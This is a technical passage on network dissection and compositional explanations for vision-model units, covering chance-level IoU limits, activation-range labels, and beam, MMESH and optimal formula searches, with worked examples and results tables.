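CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng (2022), needs no human annotators. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scores how well each probe image fits each word on a list. The user can supply a list of any length, such as the most common English words. The unit's label is the word whose scores across the images most resemble the unit's activations. Like INVERT, CLIP-Dissect works with whole images, so it can confuse things that appear together. CLIP's errors also carry over into the labels.

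MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues (2022), does not use a fixed list of concepts. They collected people's descriptions of the image regions that most strongly activate particular units, then trained a model to write such descriptions for new units. The model can produce a phrase where a fixed vocabulary has no suitable word. However, the phrase comes without a mask, so IoU cannot be computed, and researchers need another way to check whether the unit also fires where the phrase does not apply, or fails to fire where it does.

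La Rosa and Gilpin regard methods that correlate activations with concepts as complementary to compositional explanations. They did not compare the two because only compositional explanations measure overlap between regions.

### Drawing a mask for any word

Open-vocabulary segmentation produces masks without a fixed list of concepts. The model takes an image and any list of words, and labels each pixel with the word that fits it best. It can use words that were not among its training labels.

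In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin combine such a model, CAT-Seg, with compositional explanations. The user lists the concepts of interest and groups them by level of detail, such as bird species in one group and body parts in another. The model segments every probe image once for each group, so the same pixel can be "albatross" in one segmentation and "wing" in another. The program then divides each unit's activations into five ranges and searches for the formula of up to three concepts that best matches each range.

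To find out what is lost without human annotators, La Rosa and Gilpin labelled all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a Places365 ResNet-18 twice, once with human masks and once with CAT-Seg's. Both runs used ADE20K images and vocabulary. For the highest activations, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with CAT-Seg's. For the lowest, it was 0.219 and 0.212, respectively. These differences are small compared with those between units.

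The similar scores show that formulas can fit the model's masks about as well as they fit human ones, but not that the formulas are equally correct, because each score measures agreement with a different set of masks. Comparing the concepts chosen in the two runs is more informative. Between 70% and 91% were the same for the four lower ranges, but only 56% were the same for the highest range, which is the closest to what network dissection labels.

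Some of these disagreements are harmless. One unit was labelled "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with CAT-Seg's, probably for the same kind of device. Others are mistakes, as when CAT-Seg labelled vertical tanks "arcade machines". In other cases neither label was right, because the images shared a pattern the vocabulary had no word for. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute 12% of all concepts to differences in the level of detail. They attribute another 19%, pairs of concepts that rarely or never appeared in the same images, to gaps in the vocabulary.

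The method is most useful where suitable human masks are missing. La Rosa and Gilpin applied it to the bird network, with a vocabulary of species, colours, shapes and body parts. They compared it with labelling the network using ADE20K and its human masks, which produced the "pool table" labels, and with using a conventional segmentation model that had a class for "bird" but none for individual species. For the highest activations, the average IoU was 0.077 with the open vocabulary, 0.052 with ADE20K and 0.029 with the conventional model.

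They also asked 100 online workers how many of the concepts in a label were relevant to telling birds apart, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The averages were 4.30, 1.51 and 2.59. But the workers rated the conventional model higher, by 3.83 to 3.32, when asked whether the concepts appeared in the regions that activated the unit. Its label was often just "bird", which is usually correct in a collection of bird photographs.

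An open vocabulary also lets users fill gaps as they find them. Unit 1 of the scene network had a label built on "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, but its images seemed to show shops and shop windows, which ADE20K's list had no words for. When La Rosa and Gilpin added words for them, the search included those words in the formula and the score rose. The user only proposes words, and the search leaves out any that fit the unit worse than the existing ones. This gives some protection against wishful thinking, though someone who keeps adding words until the score rises will eventually find one that fits by luck.

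The segmentation model brings in errors of its own, several of which La Rosa and Gilpin describe:

- It has to give every pixel some word from the list. If the list has no word for an object, the object's pixels go to a wrong concept and spoil that concept's mask. Adding "background" or "other" helps with some models only.
- If "cat" and "animal" are in the same group, the model has to choose between them for each cat, and its training decides which one wins. Words at different levels of detail therefore belong in different groups.
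- These models learned from captions such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of an object. They do badly with patterns and other abstract features, so "horizontal lines" may still be out of reach.
- Adding one word can change the masks of all the others in its group, so the program has to draw them again. La Rosa and Gilpin saw little effect on the formulas, except in the concepts that followed NOT.
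- Memory limits the number of words in a group, and each group requires another pass over the images. The bird vocabulary needed eight.

The first of these errors may explain the method's weakest result. With images from Pascal VOC 2012, whose vocabulary has only 20 kinds of object, the average IoU for the highest activations was 0.077 with human masks and 0.051 with CAT-Seg's. CAT-Seg had to assign one of the 20 words to every pixel, whereas human annotators could leave a pixel unnamed when none applied.

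### What to report with a label

Since the same unit can be labelled a horse detector or a pool table detector, a label should come with at least the probe dataset, the number and kinds of concepts in the vocabulary, and whether people or a model drew the masks. If a model drew them, its accuracy on the relevant kind of concept should be included too. It also helps to state how many probe images contain the winning concept, because a rare concept has a low ceiling on its IoU and its score can depend on a few photographs. The report should also say how closely the probe images resemble the training images, ideally based on a test like the one in which a new last layer reproduces the network's predictions.

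The most informative thing to add to a unit's label is a second label from a different dataset, along with each label's score on the other dataset. A fair report would give unit 239's best match as "horse" on Pascal's human-annotated objects and parts (IoU 0.171) and "pool table" on ADE20K (IoU 0.069). "Horse" scores only 0.011 on ADE20K, which is closer to the network's training images.

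## Choosing the activation threshold and the score cutoff

Whether a unit counts as a detector depends on the activation threshold, set at the top 0.5% of activations, and the IoU cutoff of 0.04. Bau and colleagues chose both values in 2017, and later researchers have mostly kept them. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), for example, gives both as part of the method's definition. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin still describe a unit with an IoU below 0.04 as not interpretable. How hard it is to reach 0.04 depends on the activation threshold, which sets the size of the unit mask.

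### What the two numbers allow

The following limits are a derivation from the definition of IoU, not a published result. Let q be the share of all pixels that lie in the unit mask, and p the share that lie in the concept mask. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller mask, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one, so

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q).

A unit reaches this ceiling only if one mask lies entirely inside the other. Now suppose the unit fires without any regard to the concept. A fraction p of its mask will still land on the concept, so the overlap is about pq and

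chance IoU ≈ pq / (p + q − pq).

With the usual threshold, q is about 0.005. The last column below gives the fraction of the unit mask that must overlap the concept for the IoU to reach 0.04.

| Concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Unit mask needed on concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% of pixels | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% |
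| 2% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | impossible |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot pass the cutoff. The walls in the earlier invented example covered 20%, so even a unit that fired only on walls would have scored 0.025. Concepts that cover less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot pass either, which is why a perfect dog unit could fail on a dataset with very few dogs. Between these limits, the cutoff is more lenient for small concepts than for large ones.

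Colours, for example, are large concepts. Broden's eleven colours divide up all the pixels, so the average colour covers 1/11 of them, or 9.1%. For a colour of that size, 74% of the unit mask must have the right colour to reach the score cutoff. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the dataset, no unit can count as its detector, however selectively the unit responds to that colour.

The shares p and q must be computed on the same images as the IoU, which are only those with annotations in the concept's category. If the 47 textures divided the texture photographs equally, each would cover about 2% of the pixels in those photographs, but far less of Broden as a whole. A unit that responds to textures might also fire on 3% of the pixels in those photographs but only 0.5% overall. The chance score for a texture would then be 0.012 instead of 0.004, and a concept could cover up to 75% of the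 pixels and still pass the cutoff.

### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the cutoff surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. Even their best example has an IoU of only about 0.3, which Freiesleben interprets as a 30% match between the unit and the concept. Freiesleben adds that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cutoff, about a quarter of the concepts have a matching unit, and as many as 37 units match "airplane".

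The "small fraction" is hard to reconcile with the published counts. The ResNet trained on Places had 774 units that detected objects. If its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, as in ResNet-152, that is 38% of the layer, not counting units that detected parts, scenes or textures.

Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stayed stable under other cutoffs. This partly supports using 0.04 to compare networks, but it does not address Freiesleben's main concern, which is whether an IoU of 0.04 justifies saying that a particular unit represents a concept.

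Even rankings can change when the networks are close. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, labelled two publicly available versions of VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet. They counted the distinct concepts in two layers, first giving every unit its best label and then applying the cutoff:

| Layer | Version | No cutoff | IoU above 0.04 |
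|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the fourth block | TorchVision | 114 | 51 |
| Last of the fourth block | Network dissection | 118 | 47 |
| Last of the fifth block | TorchVision | 144 | 96 |
| Last of the fifth block | Network dissection | 144 | 102 |

The deeper layer has more concepts with or without the cutoff, but its lead grows from about a quarter more to roughly twice as many. In the earlier layer, the TorchVision version is slightly behind without the cutoff and slightly ahead with it.

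The cutoff also changes what a layer seems to detect. In the earlier layer of the TorchVision version, objects, parts and textures were about equally common without the cutoff, at 35, 34 and 31 concepts. With the cutoff, the counts fell to 10, 15 and 22, so textures were the most common.

The limits derived above support arguments both for and against the cutoff. One argument for it is that the chance score for a mask of 0.5% never exceeds 0.005, however large the concept is, so a score of 0.04 is at least eight times chance. An IoU of 0.3 is also better than it sounds. At that score, two masks of the same size each have 46% of their area inside the other. If one mask is four times as large as the other, no unit can score above 0.25.

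However, the same cutoff is stricter for some concepts than for others. It may require 8% of the unit mask to fall on one concept, and 81% on another. A single cutoff is therefore a poor standard for judging an individual label, although it is convenient for counting detectors.

The chance formula also understates how well a label can score by luck, because it gives the expected score for one concept, whereas network dissection picks the best of 1,197. With so many candidates, some will fit by luck, especially rare ones. For example, if a scene appears in only ten of a dataset's 20,000 photographs, a unit that happened to fire across the whole of five of them would score 0.048 and count as a detector of that scene.

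The INVERT paper, *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, compared the best IoU of units in a ResNet-18 with the IoU of randomly chosen concepts. The random concepts had much lower IoU, which rules out the idea that any label would fit equally well. A fairer comparison would let the random baseline choose its best concept too.

The same paper has an example of the opposite error. Photographs of the ocean are among those that most strongly activate unit 269 of this network, yet the unit's IoU with "ocean" is 0. Lowering the cutoff would not correct this kind of error, and a score below the cutoff is weak evidence that a unit is unrelated to a concept.

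### Loosening the threshold

Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold for the fifth layer of an AlexNet to let between 0.25% and 4% of activations pass. Fewer objects appeared among the labels when less than 0.5% passed, while at higher percentages the labels became more general and many units matched colours, textures or large regions. One unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best label for both was "brown". Zhou and colleagues prefer a tight threshold because it reveals such differences between units.

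Concept size explains part of this shift. At a 0.5% threshold, a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels can score up to 1, while a colour that covers 9.1% can score at most 0.055. At 4%, the small concept can reach only 0.125 and the colour 0.44. Loosening the threshold therefore favours large concepts even if the unit responds to the same concepts at lower activations.

Letting more activations pass the threshold also weakens the cutoff. When 4% of the activations pass, the chance score for a very common concept approaches 0.04, so a label could nearly reach the cutoff by chance. Even the top 1% that Bau, Zhu and colleagues used in 2020 doubles the largest possible chance score to 0.01 and allows concepts that cover up to 25% of the pixels to reach the cutoff. Anyone who changes the threshold should therefore reconsider the cutoff.

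La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that the size of a unit's mask only partly explains its label. They labelled 100 units with formulas, first using the top 0.5% of activations and then widening the range in steps to the top 50%. They then repeated this starting with the smallest activations above zero. High and low ranges of equal size produced different mixtures of colours, objects and other categories. Since the masks were the same size, the difference must come from where the unit was strongly or weakly active.

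Their other argument is less convincing. They note that colours and objects have masks of similar average area within a photograph, yet a looser threshold makes colours more common among the labels and objects less common. But colours can still cover a much larger share of the dataset, because the average colour appears in about 120 times as many Broden images as the average object.

### Labels for five activation ranges

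La Rosa and colleagues replace the single threshold with five activation ranges per unit. They divide the unit's non-zero activations into five groups with k-means, which starts with five centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The smallest and largest values in each group set the limits of a range. All pixels with activations in that range form a unit mask, and the program searches for the formula of up to three concepts that best fits the mask. A search heuristic called MMESH makes it practical to run this search five times per unit.

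Dividing the activations at fixed percentiles would be simpler, but it could split one concept's activations between two ranges, and the search might then miss the concept. La Rosa and colleagues also tried 10 and 15 groups. Fewer than about 30% of the resulting labels were new, and the scores were slightly lower.

Their main results are for the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with ADE20K as the probe dataset. The last column covers 128 randomly chosen units.

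| Activation range | Average IoU | Unit mask inside label | Label inside unit mask | Unspecialised units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The IoU falls steadily from the lowest activation range to the highest. The same happened in an AlexNet, where it fell from 0.25 to 0.06, and in the later ResNet-18 experiment in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. One might conclude that the weakest activations have the clearest meaning.

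The chance formula shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose the lowest range covers 34% of all pixels and its label covers 54%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, 54% of the unit mask would lie inside the label and 34% of the label inside the unit mask, exactly as in the table. The IoU would be

(0.54 × 0.34) / (0.54 + 0.34 − 0.54 × 0.34) = 0.26.

So nearly all of the 0.27 could be chance. If the highest range covers 2% of the pixels and its label covers 2.4%, the chance score is only 0.011, and the observed 0.09 is about eight times as high. These mask sizes are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact values. Large masks overlap a great deal by chance, so IoUs from ranges of different sizes cannot be compared directly.

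**Default labels.** The labels also suggest that the lowest range has little specific meaning. They are often unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur for many units. La Rosa and colleagues ran their method on untrained networks, whose weights are still random, and found labels of this kind in all five ranges. They call these default labels because the search converges to them when activations are random. A range with a default label is unspecialised. Occasionally a label begins like a default label but ends with a more specific concept, and La Rosa and colleagues call such a range weakly specialised.

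The chance formula explains why default labels take this form. For a unit mask of any fixed size, the chance score rises with the size of the concept. If a unit's activations are unrelated to the image, the highest-scoring logical formula will therefore tend to be the one covering the most pixels. Joining common colours with OR easily covers a large part of every photograph. This prediction is only approximate because even random kernels respond to differences in brightness and colour.

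Default labels depend on how close the activations are to zero, rather than on whether they are the lowest. The ResNet-18 layer ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its weakest activations fall in the first range. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer of DenseNet-161 without a ReLU, where activations can be negative and values near zero fall in the middle. In this layer, 95% of the units were unspecialised in the third range, but only 5% in the lowest and 5% in the highest. The average IoUs, from the lowest range to the highest, were 0.14, 0.26, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.11, so scores were again high where default labels were common. In such a layer, strongly negative activations may have specific labels that cannot be found with the usual threshold.

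The network can still use activations that receive a default label. When La Rosa and colleagues masked one range of activations at a time, masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and masking each of the others changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, almost as many as masking the whole highest range. The strongest activations therefore have a large effect given how few they are, but a label based on them alone leaves out much of what influences the network.

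In layers with a ReLU, La Rosa and colleagues found that lower activation ranges tend to match general concepts such as "building" or "sky", while higher ranges match more specific ones. They call this progressive specialisation. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Lower activations also tend to fall around the object that the highest activations cover.

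We would expect some of this from the procedure alone. An enlarged activation map changes gradually, so every peak is surrounded by lower values. If a unit fires strongly on towers, those lower values will often fall on the sky, and "sky" will match a lower range even if the unit does not respond to sky itself. Larger masks also favour larger concepts. These effects cannot explain everything, because the untrained networks had default labels in every range, with no progression towards specific objects.

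Other units match unrelated concepts in different ranges, as unit 368 does with windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of the units they inspected had unrelated labels when they considered all five ranges. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that, in language models, different concepts produce distinct, roughly bell-shaped distributions of activation within the same neuron. Those neurons produce single numbers rather than grids, so the finding supports the idea of activation ranges but not any particular method of matching them to pixels.

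### Checking a label against both numbers

Researchers should first test a label at several thresholds, such as those that the top 0.25%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% of activations pass. If the label changes from "horse" to "brown" only at the loosest threshold, "horse" is still a reasonable description of the unit's strongest responses. If it changes to an unrelated object between 0.25% and 1%, readers have more reason to doubt it. Reporting the label at each threshold shows them how narrow the claim is.

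The next step is to measure p and q on the images used for the score, and to report the score with its chance level and ceiling. The entry for the invented lamp unit would then be "lamp: IoU 0.087, chance 0.004, ceiling 0.25".

There is also a score with a correction for chance built in. ImRoU, which Harth introduced in 2022 and La Rosa and colleagues describe, subtracts a multiple r of the expected accidental overlap in each image:

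ImRoU = Σ (|M ∩ L| − r · |M| · |L| / n) / |M ∪ L|,

where M is the unit mask, L the label's mask and n the number of pixels in the image. Harth used it to reduce the number of scene labels, and the formula shows why it has this effect. A scene label covers the whole image, so |L| = n and the accidental overlap equals the actual one. With r = 1, every scene label scores zero, even for a unit that fires only in photographs of that scene. The correction is therefore unsuitable if scenes are among the concepts of interest. Reporting the chance level separately avoids this problem.

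Finally, the researcher should compare the labels with those from an untrained network of the same architecture, labelling the same layer with the same images, vocabulary and thresholds. Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights in their 2017 comparison, and La Rosa and colleagues used untrained networks to identify default labels. A label that is common among the untrained units gives little information about a trained unit.

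One alternative to the 0.04 cutoff is to accept a trained unit's label only if its IoU is higher than the best IoUs of 95% of the untrained units. Each untrained unit is also matched with the best of all the available concepts, so this cutoff accounts for lucky matches that the chance formula leaves out.

The control must use the same kind of label and the same search, since both affect the score. In La Rosa and colleagues' AlexNet, the average IoU for the top 0.5% of activations was 0.03 with single concepts and 0.05 with formulas of up to three, so the average crossed 0.04 although the units hadn't changed. A better search can also raise the average past 0.04. It rose from 0.039 to 0.041 for the DenseNet units where La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal search found a different formula from the usual search. Each activation range also needs its own control, because a score of 0.27 could be close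 to chance in the lowest range and far above it in the highest.

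## Searching for a logical formula

Network dissection can score every concept on its list, but those concepts can form too many formulas for any program to score them all. A compositional explanation is therefore the best formula that a particular search found. Two searches that use the same images, masks and threshold can find different formulas for the same unit, sometimes with different meanings.

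### What the operators do to a mask

A formula starts as a single concept and grows one concept at a time, through OR, AND or AND NOT. An example from Mu and Andreas is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". OR merges the masks for water and river, and AND NOT removes the blue pixels from the result. AND without NOT keeps only the pixels that two masks share. The result is always a single mask, so the program can score it by IoU like any concept mask.

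OR can only enlarge a mask, while AND and AND NOT can only shrink it. So only OR can add overlap with the unit mask. The other two raise the score by removing pixels where the unit doesn't fire.

Mu and Andreas's definition allows any two formulas to be combined, but their search only adds a single concept to an existing formula. It therefore cannot build "(white AND table) OR (black AND chair)", which joins two pairs. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that this work also follows two conventions: no concept appears twice in a formula, and no operator may include a pixel that neither side covers. The second convention excludes OR NOT, since "lamp OR NOT wall" would include the sky, the floor and everything else that isn't wall.

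Most studies use only OR, AND and AND NOT, but other operators are possible. Mu and Andreas left ABOVE and BELOW for later work, and for a language network they added NEIGHBORS, which joins the five words closest in meaning to a given word. In 2022 Harth introduced operators for relative position. For example, "chair CLOSE TO table" keeps chairs only where a table is nearby.

### Too many formulas to score

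With n concepts and three operators, the number of formulas of up to three concepts is

n + 3n(n − 1) + 9n(n − 1)(n − 2).

For the 1,198 concepts that La Rosa and Gilpin take from Broden, this comes to about 15.4 billion. Some are duplicates, such as "lamp OR bed" and "bed OR lamp", but removing them does not change the scale of the problem. For each formula, the program has to build a mask and compare it with the unit mask over the whole probe dataset.

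La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that an exhaustive search would take about 400 million hours, assuming 0.005 seconds per formula, but their own count of formulas gives about 21,000 hours, or almost two and a half years, for one unit. Exhaustive search is still impractical, because a layer of 512 units would take more than 1,200 years. Longer formulas would take far more time to search, since the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used can form more than 10³⁴ formulas of ten concepts.

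### Beam search on six pixels

Beam search extends only the best few formulas of each length. Mu and Andreas first score all single concepts and keep the ten best. They extend each of these with every other concept and every operator, keep the ten best new formulas, and repeat until they reach a maximum length. Each round of extension requires scoring about 33,000 formulas (10 formulas × 3 operators × 1,104 concepts).

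A small example shows what this can miss. It uses masks from La Rosa and Gilpin, but the search is added here as an illustration. The probe dataset has six pixels, and the unit fires on the first three.

| | Mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 111000 | – |
| A | 110011 | 2/5 |
| B | 110100 | 1/2 |
| C | 101011 | 2/5 |

Take a beam of three, so that all three concepts survive the first step. They can form twelve different pairs:

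| Formula | Mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 110000 | 2/3 |
| A OR C | 111011 | 3/5 |
| B OR C | 111111 | 1/2 |
| A OR B | 110111 | 1/3 |
| B AND C | 100000 | 1/3 |
| A AND NOT C | 010000 | 1/3 |
| C AND NOT A | 001000 | 1/3 |
| B AND NOT C | 010100 | 1/4 |
| A AND C | 100011 | 1/5 |
| C AND NOT B | 001011 | 1/5 |
| A AND NOT B | 000011 | 0 |
| B AND NOT A | 000100 | 0 |

The search keeps the first three rows and adds the remaining concept to each. None of the nine new formulas beats 2/3. The closest, (A OR C) AND B, has the same mask as A AND B, so it has the same score. The search returns A AND B.

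The best formula is (C AND NOT A) OR B. Its mask is 111100, which covers all three of the unit's pixels and one other, for an IoU of 3/4. Beam search never builds this formula because the search discards C AND NOT A at the second step. C AND NOT A supplies the one unit pixel that B misses, but the search scores it on its own, and a single pixel gives an IoU of only 1/3.

Since the search adds concepts one at a time, it can reach the best formula only through C AND NOT A. If it starts from B and adds OR C, then AND NOT A, the result is (B OR C) AND NOT A. This removes A's pixels from B as well as from C, leaving 001100, with an IoU of 1/4.

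A beam of seven would be wide enough here because it would keep every pair that scores 1/3 or more. With a real vocabulary, we can't tell from the beam's result whether a wider beam would have found a better formula.

### Skipping formulas that cannot reach the beam

Beam search spends most of its time building masks for formulas that score badly. La Rosa and colleagues, who needed a separate formula for each activation range, avoid much of this work with MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic). MMESH computes an upper bound on each candidate formula's IoU without building its mask. The search then computes the exact IoU only for candidates whose upper bound is high enough for a place in the beam.

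The bound needs a few numbers per image, which are cheap to look up. Let m be the size of the unit mask in that image. Let i be the overlap between the unit mask and the existing formula, and j the overlap between the unit mask and the new concept. The largest overlap that the extended formula could have is

- OR: min(i + j, m)
- AND: min(i, j)
- AND NOT: min(i, m − j).

The bound for AND NOT holds because the new concept covers j of the unit's m pixels, so a formula that excludes the concept can overlap the unit in at most m − j pixels. In the six-pixel example, C AND NOT A has m = 3, i = 2 and j = 2, so the overlap is at most 1 and the IoU cannot exceed 1/3. The beam already holds three formulas that score 1/2 or more, so the search can skip this one.

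MMESH also needs the smallest possible size of the formula's mask, because a larger mask means a larger union and a lower score. To estimate this size, it uses two rectangles for each concept in each image, one enclosing the concept's region and one inside it. If the enclosing rectangles of a lamp and a bed do not touch, the two regions cannot overlap, so the mask for "lamp OR bed" must be as large as both regions together. For AND, the overlap of the two inner rectangles gives a minimum size.

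La Rosa and colleagues measured the saving on 100 units, with formulas of up to three concepts:

| Search | Formulas scored exactly, per unit |
|---|---|
| Standard beam search | 39,656 |
| Bound from mask sizes only | 23,602 |
| Bound from overlaps, without rectangles | 5,990 |
| MMESH | 129 |

The time fell from more than 60 minutes per unit to less than two. The average of 129 scores per unit has a standard deviation of 712, so a few units must have needed far more than the rest.

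MMESH never underestimates a formula's IoU, so it returns the same result as the standard beam search and has the same weakness. In the example, it correctly calculates that C AND NOT A scores no more than 1/3 and discards it, even though the search needs that formula to reach the best answer.

### A search that guarantees the best formula

In November 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin published the first search that is certain to find the best formula, and they presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It also uses bounds, but they apply both to a formula and to every formula that could still be built from it.

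The method starts by dividing the annotated pixels into two kinds. A unique pixel belongs to exactly one concept, and a common pixel belongs to several. In the example, the third pixel belongs only to C and the fourth only to B, so these two are unique and the other four are common. For each concept, the program counts the pixels where the unit fires (hits) and those where it doesn't (extras):

| Concept | Unique hits | Common hits | Unique extras | Common extras |
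|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The IoU follows directly from these counts:

IoU = hits / (size of the unit mask + extras).

For B, this gives 2 / (3 + 1) = 1/2, as before.

The division is useful because the unique pixel counts can be calculated exactly. Joining a new concept to a formula with OR adds the concept's unique counts to the formula's. AND reduces the unique counts to zero, since no unique pixel lies in two concepts, and AND NOT leaves the formula's unique counts unchanged.

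Only the common pixels are uncertain. The conference slides of La Rosa and Gilpin give an example in which "dog" and "white" have two common hits each. "Dog OR white" then has at least two common hits, if both concepts hit the same two pixels, and at most four.

The program uses these counts to compute an upper bound on the score for each branch, which is all the formulas that begin the same way. C AND NOT A has one hit and no extras. If one more concept can follow, OR might add the two missing hits without any extras, which would give a perfect score. The upper bound is therefore 1, so the search keeps the branch even though C AND NOT A itself scores only 1/3. Adding B with OR brings two more hits and one extra, so the IoU is 3 / (3 + 1) = 3/4.

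A OR B also scores 1/3 but has less potential. It already has three extras, which further ORs cannot remove, so no formula that extends it with more ORs can score above 3 / (3 + 3) = 1/2. Once the search has found a formula that scores 2/3, it can discard all these extensions without evaluating them.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Count the hits and extras for every concept, and compute an upper and a lower bound for each branch.
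2. Take the branch with the highest upper bound. If that bound is a rough one, compute a tighter one and put the branch back.
3. If the formula can still grow, extend it with every concept and operator, and compute rough bounds for the new branches.
4. If the formula is complete, score it exactly. Use the exact counts to correct the bounds of other formulas that share its beginning.
5. Discard every branch whose upper bound lies below the highest lower bound found so far. Return to step 2 until no branch is left that could beat the best formula.

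The lower bounds let the search discard branches before it has scored many formulas exactly. La Rosa and Gilpin explain that without these bounds, the list of open branches could only grow until the search had examined the branches one by one.

The rough bounds use totals for the whole dataset, while the tighter ones use separate counts for each image. Suppose one concept has ten common hits in the first image and none in the second, and another concept has the reverse. If they are joined with AND, the bound from the totals is min(10, 10) = 10 hits, while the bound from the separate counts is min(10, 0) + min(0, 10) = 0. The tighter bound takes much longer to compute, so the program computes it only for branches that look promising.

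The guarantee holds for one unit mask, one set of concept masks, a fixed maximum length and the conventions described above. A formula that joins two pairs of concepts might score higher. New operators would need their own bounds, and an operator such as OR NOT would invalidate the counts.

### How long the searches take

La Rosa and Gilpin timed four searches on 50 units from the last convolutional layer of a Places365 ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam size of five. They used three probe datasets. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has few concepts, and the extended version of ADE20K has many. Concepts do not overlap in either of these datasets, but they often do in Broden, the third.

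| | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Broden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 25 | 847 | 1,198 |
| Standard beam search | 2.8 s | 450 s | 5,929 s |
| Beam search with MMESH | 10.4 s | 38 s | 102 s |
| Beam search with hit and extra counts | 0.2 s | 12 s | 123 s |
| Optimal search | 0.08 s | 91 s | 5,768 s |

When concepts don't overlap, every annotated pixel is unique and the counts are exact, so the optimal search had to score only one formula per unit. The problem is also simpler because joining two separate concepts with AND leaves nothing, and joining them with AND NOT has no effect. On Broden, the optimal search computed about 128 million estimates per unit and exact scores for an average of 47 formulas.

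At 5,768 seconds per unit, the optimal search would take 34 days to label a layer of 512 units on a single graphics card, compared with about 15 hours for MMESH. The optimal search is slowest for units that no formula fits well, because many branches then have similar bounds. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running a beam search first and reserving the optimal search for units that pass the usual cutoff of 0.04.

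Optimal search time also grows exponentially with the maximum formula length, so beam search remains the practical choice for long formulas. Beam search is faster with the new counts than with MMESH. When La Rosa and Gilpin raised the maximum length from 3 to 20 concepts on ADE20K, the time per unit rose from 0.6 to 27 minutes with MMESH, but only from 0.2 to 0.4 minutes with the counts.

### What the optimal formulas changed

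On Broden, the beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of units in the ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. La Rosa and Gilpin later reported 26% for EfficientViT, a more recent vision transformer. The problem persisted with a wider activation range. When they labelled the highest of five activation ranges in the DenseNet, the search still missed the optimal formula for 33% of units.

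The scores barely moved. Among the units whose formula changed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.046 to 0.049 in the AlexNet. Anyone who uses beam search to compare average scores between layers therefore has little to worry about. But most of the new formulas contain different concepts, and some of them read very differently:

| Unit | Beam search | IoU | Optimal search | IoU |
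|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 87 | (alley OR corridor) AND NOT wall | 0.0791 | (floor AND corridor) OR alley | 0.0908 |
| ResNet 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 |
| ResNet 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | (pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
| ResNet 41 | (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |
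| AlexNet 21 | (road AND street) AND NOT white | 0.0281 | (waiting room OR poolroom) AND floor | 0.0313 |

Beam search fails on unit 87 for the same reason as in the six-pixel example. If the beam had contained "floor AND corridor", the next step would have tried adding "OR alley" and found the better formula. La Rosa and Gilpin note that the formulas beam search misses often contain AND or AND NOT. We would expect this, because an intermediate formula with a small mask tends to score badly by itself.

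For units 87 and 56, the optimal formula is also easier to understand. Unit 56 appears to respond to the furniture in dining rooms, and the lamp was misleading. For unit 39, the optimal formula is harder to understand, because a mixture of pillows, pool tables and swimming pools replaced a label about beds. The search maximises overlap and does not favour formulas that make sense.

In unit 41, the label changed from rubble and meat to pink mountains because the new formula scored only 0.0004 higher. The two formulas describe the unit almost equally well, and slightly different masks could easily reverse their order. In AlexNet's unit 21, the label moved from outdoor streets to indoor floors, but both scores are below 0.04, too low to read much into either.

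La Rosa and Gilpin mention the option of returning every formula that scores within a chosen margin of the best. Readers would have more to take in, but they would see which parts of a label are stable. For unit 41, only "butcher's shop" appears in both formulas.

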